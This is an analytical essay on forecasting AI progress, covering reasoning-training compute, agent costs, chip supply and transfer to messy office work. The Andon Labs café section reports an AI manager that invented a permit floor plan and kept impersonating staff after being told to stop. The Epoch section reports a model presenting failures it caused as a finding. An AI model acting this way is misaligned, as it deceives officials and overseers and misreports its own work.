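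According to the reply, the slopes themselves may also be unreliable, because Ord took them from a handful of points on charts without numbers, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. His November revision partly addresses this by reproducing a version of the o1 charts on which OpenAI had marked the relative amounts of compute, which are enough to calculate a slope. But the slopes are still based on only a few points, all from one company and one kind of exam.

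Epoch AI's more important objection is that better algorithms change the slope. OpenAI had little reason to make reasoning training efficient while it was a tiny share of the budget, and methods have probably improved a lot since. Because the slope determines an exponent, a modest improvement in it greatly reduces the compute needed. If the slope doubled, lifting a score from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more reasoning training compute instead of 10,000 times. Ord's millionfold requirement would fall to a thousandfold, which would take five years instead of ten if compute grew fourfold a year.

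As evidence that slopes can change this much, Epoch AI points to the study by Khatri and colleagues. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on comparing methods of reinforcement learning, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers tracked its success rate on another 1,000 from the same collection. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run:

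R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. By Epoch AI's reading, the curve for the best combination of methods, called ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of the curve for the method DeepSeek used.

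A steeper curve also reaches its ceiling sooner. In one set of ScaleRL runs, B was about 2, which means the model made 10% of its gain by a third of M and 90% by three times M. Most of the improvement therefore came within a single factor of ten in compute, whereas OpenAI's scores rose steadily over four factors of ten. The two cases differ in scale, and OpenAI may have changed its problems or methods. Still, better efficiency alone would only bring a developer sooner to the point where more compute stops helping, so long-run progress depends on raising the ceiling, A.

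Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling. With one of the older methods, a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of ScaleRL differed by only about 0.02. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, as did training on more problems at a time. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the reasoning training. Many other changes, including to the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

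### Stronger base models

The benefit of a larger model suggests that the slope Ord measured is specific to one base model rather than a property of reasoning training in general. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, showed them examples of written-out analysis, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text.

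They saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a similar result in a commercial product. When Cursor improved the base model's predictions through further pretraining on code, the model also did better after reinforcement learning.

A company that expands both stages can therefore expect more from reasoning training than Ord's fixed slope implies. The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning also rose as the total budget grew, from 5% to 32% for the chess model with 20 million parameters.

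That share may not keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives the best division of compute for a simplified task and adds a third way to spend it, training on worked solutions. In this model, the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the total budget grows, and it is larger when the worked solutions contain more errors. Neither result comes from a frontier model, so the best split at that scale remains uncertain.

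### The supply of problems

More compute helps only if the model has suitable problems to train on, with checkable answers and the right difficulty. In common versions of reinforcement learning, each attempt gets credit equal to its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that problem. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and four of sixteen attempts succeed, the successful ones get +0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every attempt gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from them.

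Problems therefore become less useful for training as the model learns to solve them. Once a model solves a problem 99% of the time, only about 15% of groups of attempts at it contain a failure to learn from. Khatri and colleagues dropped any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts, which raised the final success rate. Some problems that used to be too hard become useful as the model improves, but a fixed collection eventually runs out of them.

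Josh You warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied problems. The ScaleRL runs are somewhat reassuring, because the model trained repeatedly on the same 52,000 problems and kept improving on ones it had never seen. But the ScaleRL curves describe a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so they can't show how much a larger set would raise the maximum performance. When the researchers trained on mathematics and programming together, performance in both still improved predictably.

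For longer tasks, a developer has to build a whole environment. Training a model on software engineering, for example, requires a working copy of a program, its dependencies, and tests that check whether a change worked. Cursor uses earlier versions of its Composer models to set up such environments and check that they run. This makes environments cheaper, but a faulty test can repeatedly reward the wrong behaviour.

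Epoch AI thinks that better and more varied tasks account for much of the recent improvement in reinforcement learning. It also thinks companies have put much of their effort into new subjects instead of improving performance in mathematics and programming as much as possible. It is also unclear how well such training carries over to work that no program can check.

Josh You also warned that a developer may need many side experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. If each new subject requires its own round of experiments, progress will cost more than the final training run alone.

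### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reasoning training might also hit a limit if it mostly makes models more reliable at what their base models could already do, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

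Yue and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. In all three areas, the models with reasoning training did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256.

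Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard problems from a school mathematics benchmark, and the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer must pass a set of tests.

If this holds generally, reasoning training can't take a model beyond what its base model can do in many attempts. There was still much room to improve within that limit, because with each of six algorithms, the trained model's success rate with one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's with 256. Once training had closed that gap, further progress would require a better base model or a stronger model to learn from. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on R1's outputs did beat its own base model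 at every number of attempts.

The models in this study were small by frontier standards, and the researchers left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. Khatri and colleagues mention the ProRL project, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and learned solution strategies that its base model lacked.

Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues help explain how both findings can be true, because the researchers could track the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened wrong moves. It improved success with one attempt throughout, but barely changed success within 16 attempts in the larger models. More pretraining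 often raised success within 16 attempts further than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning.

For forecasts based on time horizons, greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps that succeed or fail independently, and all of them must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises that to 99%, it finishes 37% of the time. This would very probably look like a new ability in a test with 256 attempts, because the original model would be unlikely to finish even once. A test with a million attempts would show that the original model could already do the task occasionally.

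## Will the cost of long reasoning hold progress back?

A model that finishes longer tasks more reliably is of little use to an employer if it costs more than the person it would replace. Much of the first reasoning models' improvement came from writing longer answers, which makes every task more expensive. If each further gain requires more thinking, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) could become as expensive as skilled workers before they are capable enough to be transformative. In that case, time horizons on METR's chart would keep growing, but hiring a person would still be cheaper for the longest tasks.

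### What an hour of AI work costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* tried to measure this in December 2025. He divides the cost of running an agent on a task at its 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. This gives an "hourly cost", where the hours are how long the task takes a human. If an agent costs $60 to run on a task that takes an engineer two hours, its hourly cost is $30.

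METR's total spending on each model doesn't reveal this cost. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets each one work until its performance levels off, and sometimes far longer. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each model's horizon grows as spending per task rises. The curves climb steeply and then flatten. On each curve he found the point where the model does an hour's worth of human work for the least money. He also marked the start of the plateau, which he defined as the point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. A human software engineer costs at least $120 an hour on the same chart.

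| Model and point on its curve | Cost per human hour of work | Share of an engineer's $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, where its plateau begins | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 | 33% |
| o3, 90-minute tasks | $350 | 292% |

Running o3 at the limit of its ability cost about $525 for a task that an engineer would do for $180, and half of its attempts failed. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that when a model has a 50% success rate across a set of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Extra attempts are therefore worth paying for only on the tasks it sometimes completes.

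Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest and at the start of the plateau. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

The correlation is across models, though, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date. His figures don't show a steady rise over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and Grok 4, from July 2025, both cost 40 cents an hour at their cheapest. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 and cost about a third as much per hour near its limit, on longer tasks. The biggest differences are between OpenAI's reasoning models and those of other companies, and Ord suspects that the chart overstates OpenAI's costs because METR estimated them from the price of o1. The gap is smaller in a later METR chart that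 counts tokens instead of dollars. He also notes that the chart covers few models, and that some didn't submit their answers until the last moment, which makes it hard to see where their plateaus begin.

### Bigger tasks or more thinking per task

Agents can become more expensive without becoming less competitive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a task that takes a person twice as long also costs about twice as much in wages. If the agent's bill also doubles, its cost relative to a person's hasn't changed, and the next doubling of task length can happen in the same way. A gain is hard to repeat only if it comes from raising the agent's cost relative to a person's, because at some point the person becomes cheaper.

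The table below starts with an agent that costs 3% as much as an engineer and compares two ways to double its horizon. One is to build a better model that works as efficiently on two-hour tasks as the old one did on one-hour tasks. The other is to let the old model think much longer. The table assumes this takes eight times the compute, which is Greenblatt's guess for some tasks that are easy to check.

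| | Engineer's cost | Agent's cost | Agent relative to engineer | Increase possible before costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, one-hour task | $120 | $3.60 | 3% | 33× |
| Better model, two-hour task | $240 | $7.20 | 3% | 33× |
| Old model thinking longer, two-hour task | $240 | $28.80 | 12% | 8× |

Longer thinking could double the horizon again, to four hours, at 48% of the engineer's cost. Another doubling, to eight hours, would raise the agent's cost to 192% of the engineer's. A developer who relies on longer thinking alone can therefore double the horizon only twice while keeping the agent cheaper than an engineer.

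A commenter on Redwood Research's post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than the horizon does. Faster cost growth matters less if agents start out cheap. If the horizon doubles every four months and the cost per task every three, the agent's cost relative to a human's doubles once a year and takes five years to rise from 3% to 100%. If the cost per task doubles every two months instead, the same rise takes about 20 months.

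Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for the size of the task, so he and Greenblatt broadly agree on what to measure but disagree about what happened. Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models that could do more at the same low relative cost. He allows for exceptions, such as some of the advances behind AI systems' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much more compute per problem. His charts use invented data to illustrate the distinction, so they aren't evidence that he is right.

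### Woodruff's test

In *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, Anders Cairns Woodruff tested the claim on METR's tasks. According to Wiblin's July 2026 review, which discusses the analysis, the cost of getting an AI to complete a task successfully stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. Models write chains of thought hundreds or thousands of times longer than they did several years ago, mainly because people give them much bigger tasks. They also write more than before on the same task, but each token has become somewhat cheaper.

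In January 2026 Wiblin suggested that longer thinking might account for more than half of the gains in 2025, and that AI was becoming uneconomical. He has since withdrawn much of that and doesn't expect the cost of inference to hold capabilities back much in the next few years. He cautions that this is one analysis of one benchmark.

Woodruff's result and Ord's highest figures can both be true. Three per cent of $120 is $3.60 an hour, which lies between Grok 4's cheapest point and the start of its plateau. Most of the tasks that a model completes are well within its ability, where it works cheaply, while Ord's highest figures come from tasks at the limit of its ability. Forecasts based on time horizons are about tasks at that limit. So a model may still be expensive when it first reaches a new horizon, even though AI labour in general doesn't seem to be getting less affordable.

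The full cost of using an agent is also higher than 3% of an engineer's cost. If that figure counts only successful attempts and half of all attempts fail, each success costs about 6%. Someone also has to check the work, and an engineer who spends 15 minutes checking a one-hour task costs $30, over eight times the agent's cost at 3%. At these prices, an employer would save more from an agent that needed less checking than from cheaper computation.

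But the cost may be lower for an AI company using its own models. According to data Wiblin cites, Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. At a 70% margin, a task that costs a customer $3.60 costs Anthropic about $1.08.

If agents cost 3% as much as people, developers could also get better results by spending more on them. Wiblin notes that for something really important, a company could let an AI think about 30 times as long and pay no more than it would for a person. He stresses that this would work only once and that the improvement might not be large. If each doubling of the horizon takes eight times the compute, as Greenblatt guesses, raising the relative cost from 3% to 100% lengthens the horizon almost sixfold. That is two and a half doublings, or ten months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. If the model has already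 reached the start of its plateau as Ord defines it, the same increase lengthens the horizon by at most about half, which is a little over two months of progress.

### How quickly the price falls

All the models in Ord's comparison were among the best when they came out. Epoch AI objected in February 2026 that such a comparison leaves out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

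Its example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2, so the cost of reaching that score fell by less than the token count did, about threefold in eight months, or a rate of a little over fivefold a year.

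The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. Someone who followed only the price per token of OpenAI's models would have concluded that AI was getting more expensive, even though the price of this result was falling. A task can also become more expensive while the price per token falls, if the model uses far more tokens. A forecaster therefore needs to know the price of a completed task.

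Other estimates of the fall are much larger. According to a summary of Epoch AI's main findings, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI says its earlier work on price trends isn't ideal for this question, because that work leaves out reasoning models and tasks where longer answers are worth paying for. It also thinks those results are unusually vulnerable to companies training on material close to the benchmark. The range of 5 to 10 is therefore a better guide to how fast the cost of agents is falling, though Epoch AI bases it on limited evidence.

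Several developments are lowering the price of long reasoning. Distillation lets small models do work that used to need large ones. Better software runs the same model with less computation, and newer chips do more computation per dollar. Developers can also train models to think more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. According to Epoch AI, models also seem to be getting exponentially better at solving problems without written reasoning, so some tasks that once needed a long chain of thought may soon need far fewer tokens. This improvement doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning and may require larger models, which cost more per token.

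Prices may not keep falling at this rate for agents doing ordinary work. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however they are trained. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of dependable work.

Chips haven't reliably become cheaper to rent, either. Wiblin says that the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, but that the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. Rents probably rose because demand grew faster than the supply of chips. If better models and software alone would have cut the price of a task fivefold in a year, a 50% increase in rents would shrink that drop to 3.3-fold.

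### Are there enough chips?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's AI chips could produce. It covers the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with an index score close to GPT-5's. The researchers calculated how quickly a rack of 72 chips could do the arithmetic and move the data, then compared their formula with 111 real test runs. After this comparison, they lowered their estimate for one kind of rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

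| Text the model has to read first | Output from all these chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second |

Output is 40 times lower in the last row than in the first because the model keeps intermediate results for all the earlier text in fast memory and has to read them again for every new token. With longer texts, each rack can therefore serve fewer users at once. An agent on a long task uses more capacity both because it writes more tokens and because each token takes more work from the chips as the text gets longer.

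Epoch AI compared this supply with how much software engineers might use. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta reportedly do, or as some engineers at Apple may, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could meet the high end of that range if the texts were short or medium-length, but not if they were long. Epoch AI expects supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough measures of demand have grown about tenfold a year. At those rates, even a tenfold surplus would disappear in just over two years. The price of the largest models would then rise, and everyday users would move to smaller ones.

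Growth in tokens overstates growth in cost, however. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, where more than 85% of the tokens agents used came from text the model had already processed. Rereading such text costs far less than processing it the first time, though it still takes up scarce memory. Since rereading also accounts for nearly all of the relative growth in usage there, demand for new computation may be growing by less than tenfold.

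Capacity for agents has also grown faster than computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares this with growth of 2.6× in computing power. The estimate runs to the second quarter of 2026, and Blackwell chips provided most of the gain, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). For agents, the newest Blackwell chip has eight times the modelled capacity of Nvidia's older H200, but in a test with one real model it delivered only about half of what the calculation predicted.

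Growth this fast probably won't last. Nvidia's next generation should bring about a 2.2-fold improvement per chip, according to the same news report, and Epoch AI expects growth in capacity to slow. Once the gains from better-suited chips run out, capacity can grow only about as fast as the chip supply. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

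*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. A year later, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that, across the whole industry, memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. This estimate includes chips that had not yet been made. The leading AI companies also don't control all of the world's AI compute, much of which goes to smaller developers, open models and other kinds of AI, as Epoch AI notes elsewhere.

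An agent can run 168 hours a week, about as many hours as four full-time employees work. If each agent achieved as much per hour as a person, 33 to 171 million agents would equal roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers. That would be more than enough for programming, since the world has about 30 million software engineers. It would not be enough for agents running on frontier models to do half of the world's paid work. That would require smaller models, more chips or agents that work much faster than people.

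### First achievement and wide use

Because reasoning is expensive, an AI can do a task before it can do it cheaply enough for wide use. The length of the delay depends on how expensive the AI is at first and how quickly its price falls. The table gives the number of months until the AI costs no more than a person.

| AI's cost at first, relative to a person | Price falls 3× a year | Price falls 5× a year | Price falls 10× a year |
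|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 34 months | 24 months |

o3 costs about three times as much as an engineer, which puts it in the top row. If later models are equally expensive when they reach each new horizon, affordable agents will improve as fast as the frontier, with a constant delay of about a year or less.

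The wait for a new horizon to become affordable grows only if the relative cost at the frontier keeps rising, as Ord fears. Suppose that cost is already above 100% and doubles every year, while the price of a given ability falls fivefold a year. Each year's new horizon then takes five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. If the frontier horizon doubles every four months, the affordable horizon doubles about every six, so the gap between them widens. Woodruff's steady 3% is evidence against such a rise in relative cost, at least for the tasks that models complete successfully.

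Some forecasts need the date when AI first achieves a capability, and others need the date when that capability becomes affordable. A forecast of when models will reach a one-month time horizon needs the date of first achievement, because METR doesn't limit the cost. Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI involves both dates. AI that does the work of scientists can count when it is first achieved, but AI that does most jobs counts only once it is affordable, because the definition limits its cost.

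For the automation of AI research, the date that matters is close to when AI can first do the work, because AI companies pay some of their staff far more than $120 an hour. A researcher who costs $2 million a year and works 2,000 hours costs $1,000 an hour, nearly three times as much as o3 at its most expensive. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Use can't keep growing that fast for long, since it would increase 4,000-fold in a year, but the growth suggests that cost wasn't yet holding these researchers back.

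An AI company may run short of chips before it runs short of money. Replacing its coders takes many agents running at once, and the chips they run on can't be used for experiments. The company therefore needs agents that use little compute, even if it can easily afford the price that customers pay. Still, it needs far fewer agents than an economy in which AI does most jobs, so high inference costs should delay automated research less than broad economic effects.

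Lower prices wouldn't yet be enough to automate some work, because the models can't do it well enough. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

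## Do skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work?

Reasoning training needs a reward, and most jobs don't have a clear one. A program can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds. A café manager who changes suppliers may not know for months whether it was a good decision, and even then can't be sure, because the weather and the competition have changed too. A developer can have a model attempt a mathematics problem sixteen times, but doing the same with the manager's decision would require sixteen cafés or a very good simulation of one. Companies have therefore trained reasoning models mostly on problems that are easy to check. If the skills carry over, the rapid progress of recent years applies to most jobs rather than mainly to programming and mathematics.

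### What each possibility does to the date

Suppose, for illustration, that models have a 16-hour horizon on tidy tasks (fully specified and easy to check) and a two-hour horizon on messy ones. If the tidy horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a work-month (167 hours) after 14 months.

If transfer is broad, training on checkable problems improves everything at about the same rate. The messy horizon then doubles every four months, as the tidy horizon does. It reaches a work-month, or any other target, one year after the tidy horizon.

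Alternatively, each field may improve only when a company trains a model for it, with suitable problems and a way to grade the answers. If 40 fields each needed a year of such work and companies could handle ten at a time, they would finish the first ten after one year and the last ten after four. They would presumably start with the fields that pay best, as they did with programming. The date for an Automated Coder would barely change, but AI that does the tasks behind half of the world's wages, one of Karnofsky's thresholds, would arrive only after companies had trained models for many separate fields.

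If skills transfer little and there is no good way to train on messy work directly, the time horizon on messy tasks might double only once a year. It would then take more than six years to reach a work-month, and the gap between messy and checkable work would keep growing. A forecaster who extrapolated METR's chart could be right about programming but years too early about most other jobs.

Wiblin lists how much these skills carry over as one of the four biggest disagreements between people who expect superintelligence around 2028 and people who think it is at least 15 years away. He knows of no published measurements of this, although AI companies may have unpublished ones.

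### A forecast from early 2025

In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI predicted that transfer would be limited. The essay defines "pure reasoning tasks" as those where the pretraining data contains plenty of relevant information and a program or another model can check solutions cheaply. Mathematics and programming exercises qualify, and legal writing and financial modelling might, because good work is easy to recognise. The essay puts most economically valuable tasks outside this group. For example, the internet has many instructions for using video-editing software, but the judgment that makes a good edit mostly isn't written down, and checking each edit is slow and expensive.

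The essay gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving theorems. To count, the AI would have to correctly prove or disprove an arbitrary statement within 30 days more often than any individual mathematician could. The essay predicted that agents that reliably operate a computer would come "significantly later", but gave no date.

The mathematical half looks on course. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and helped to solve open problems. Earlier, in May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. According to Wiblin, it used an ordinary chain of thought, with no mathematical software, and tried approaches until one succeeded. Neither result meets the essay's condition, which concerns the average success rate on arbitrary statements.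 FrontierMath problems require answers, not proofs, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computation it used on other open problems without solving them.

Whether these skills carry over to agents' work depends largely on how reliable the agents need to be. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long. ShellBench tests agents on personal chores involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. The leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks every time across three identical runs. On one task, agents overlooked a child who needed collecting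 from school in 79.5% of attempts.

So the essay seems to be right about the order in which different kinds of work improve. The delay it predicted may be too long, because programmers began handing whole projects to agents in December 2025, less than a year after the essay was published. But programming was the kind of work it predicted would improve first.

### Office tasks with everything supplied

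OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on well-defined office tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which come from 44 occupations. One task is to write a report to a chief of police about buying new rifles. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, OpenAI's models went from winning roughly 10% of these comparisons to 35% in a year, and Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals.

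Wiblin puts the best models of that time at about 40%. He reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But human experts graded the first results and AI models graded the later ones, and Wiblin thinks a human panel might have been less generous. He is still confident that the models improved a lot, because less than a year earlier the AI graders had preferred the human work.

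Human judgment isn't a firm standard here either. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on part of GDPval, according to a SemiAnalysis critique summarised in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

AI graders make it harder to separate checkable work from other work. If a model can judge a sales forecast well enough to score a benchmark, a developer can use the same judgment as a reward in training. A higher GDPval score may then come mostly from direct training on office work rather than from skills learned in mathematics.

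OpenAI has done at least some training of this sort. It says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it trained GPT-6.2 Astra to make slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of fields such as law and accounting. It also reports that the model's pass rate on a set of legal assignments was more than twice Claude Fable 5.2's. These two models had the highest scores on Epoch's index, so such a large difference in one field suggests results there depend on more than general ability. This is some evidence for separate training in each field, though the figures are OpenAI's own and the difference could have other causes.

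### When the model has to find the facts

Every GDPval task comes with the information needed to do it. SemiAnalysis released a harder test, GDPx, in November 2026. In its finance example, a fund is buying a majority stake in a snack company, and the model has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files. Under30CEO reports that the best model scored 12% across eleven fields, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. *The promise of reasoning models* described large improvements as plausible in both. Models may well draft a good contract once someone has collected the facts, but collecting them is much of the work in a real job.

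AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that sets a month of work in areas such as product management, had a similar result in mid-2026. The top model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3% of the tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models overlooked files or handed in unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could only be found by combining several sources. Such omissions are probably harder to train away, because a grader has to know the details to notice that they are missing.

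The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in architecture, video, data analysis and other fields. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. The newer models also had better supporting software, so part of the increase came from the software.

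### Running a business

Vending-Bench 2 is a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and tries to make as much profit as possible from a vending machine. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. The models rarely stop to work out how to win the game. But the best strategy is odd, since it involves talking suppliers into nearly free stock and selling only high-margin items, such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some newer models also earn less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

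Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of real businesses. In its Stockholm café, an AI manager called Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and ordered supplies. But it sometimes missed the ordering deadline, which left the café without coffee or food, and it bought 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. At a shop in San Francisco run by a version of Claude, the balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Claude handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning.

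Wiblin considers it a partial success that both businesses operate at all, and most new cafés run by people fail too. There are only two businesses, and no human manager is running an identical one for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss the AI caused. Anyone who tried to use profit as a training reward would face the same problem.

It takes less time to test whether a model can plan a business than whether it can run one. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the blog's author asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that earns at least $20,000 a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the service's first issues. It will take months to find out whether anyone pays for them.

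### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, where it can judge the quality of the results. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, which failed every task (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*). In a larger test in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

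*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AIs generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch could hand a task over completely only if a model scored 100%, because otherwise somebody would have to find and fix the mistakes. The remaining 35% may also be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

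Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models in the November test also all fell short of the employee standard. This kind of result can hide progress, because a model that improves from poor to nearly acceptable still fails. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered, so the test gets harder as models improve. In October it removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

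### Is the gap closing?

Models have improved on messy work, but that doesn't show whether their performance on it is catching up with their performance on tidy work. Ignoring ties, the best models' success rate rose from about 40% to 95% on GDPval and from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. The gain in percentage points was four times as large on GDPval, so the gap widened. But the success rate multiplied by only 2.4 on GDPval and by more than six on the Remote Labor Index, so in relative terms models improved faster on the messier test. Results on Vending-Bench 2 are ambiguous even on their own, because models went from one-sixtieth of a good human result to one-sixth, but the shortfall only fell from about $59,000 to $50,000.

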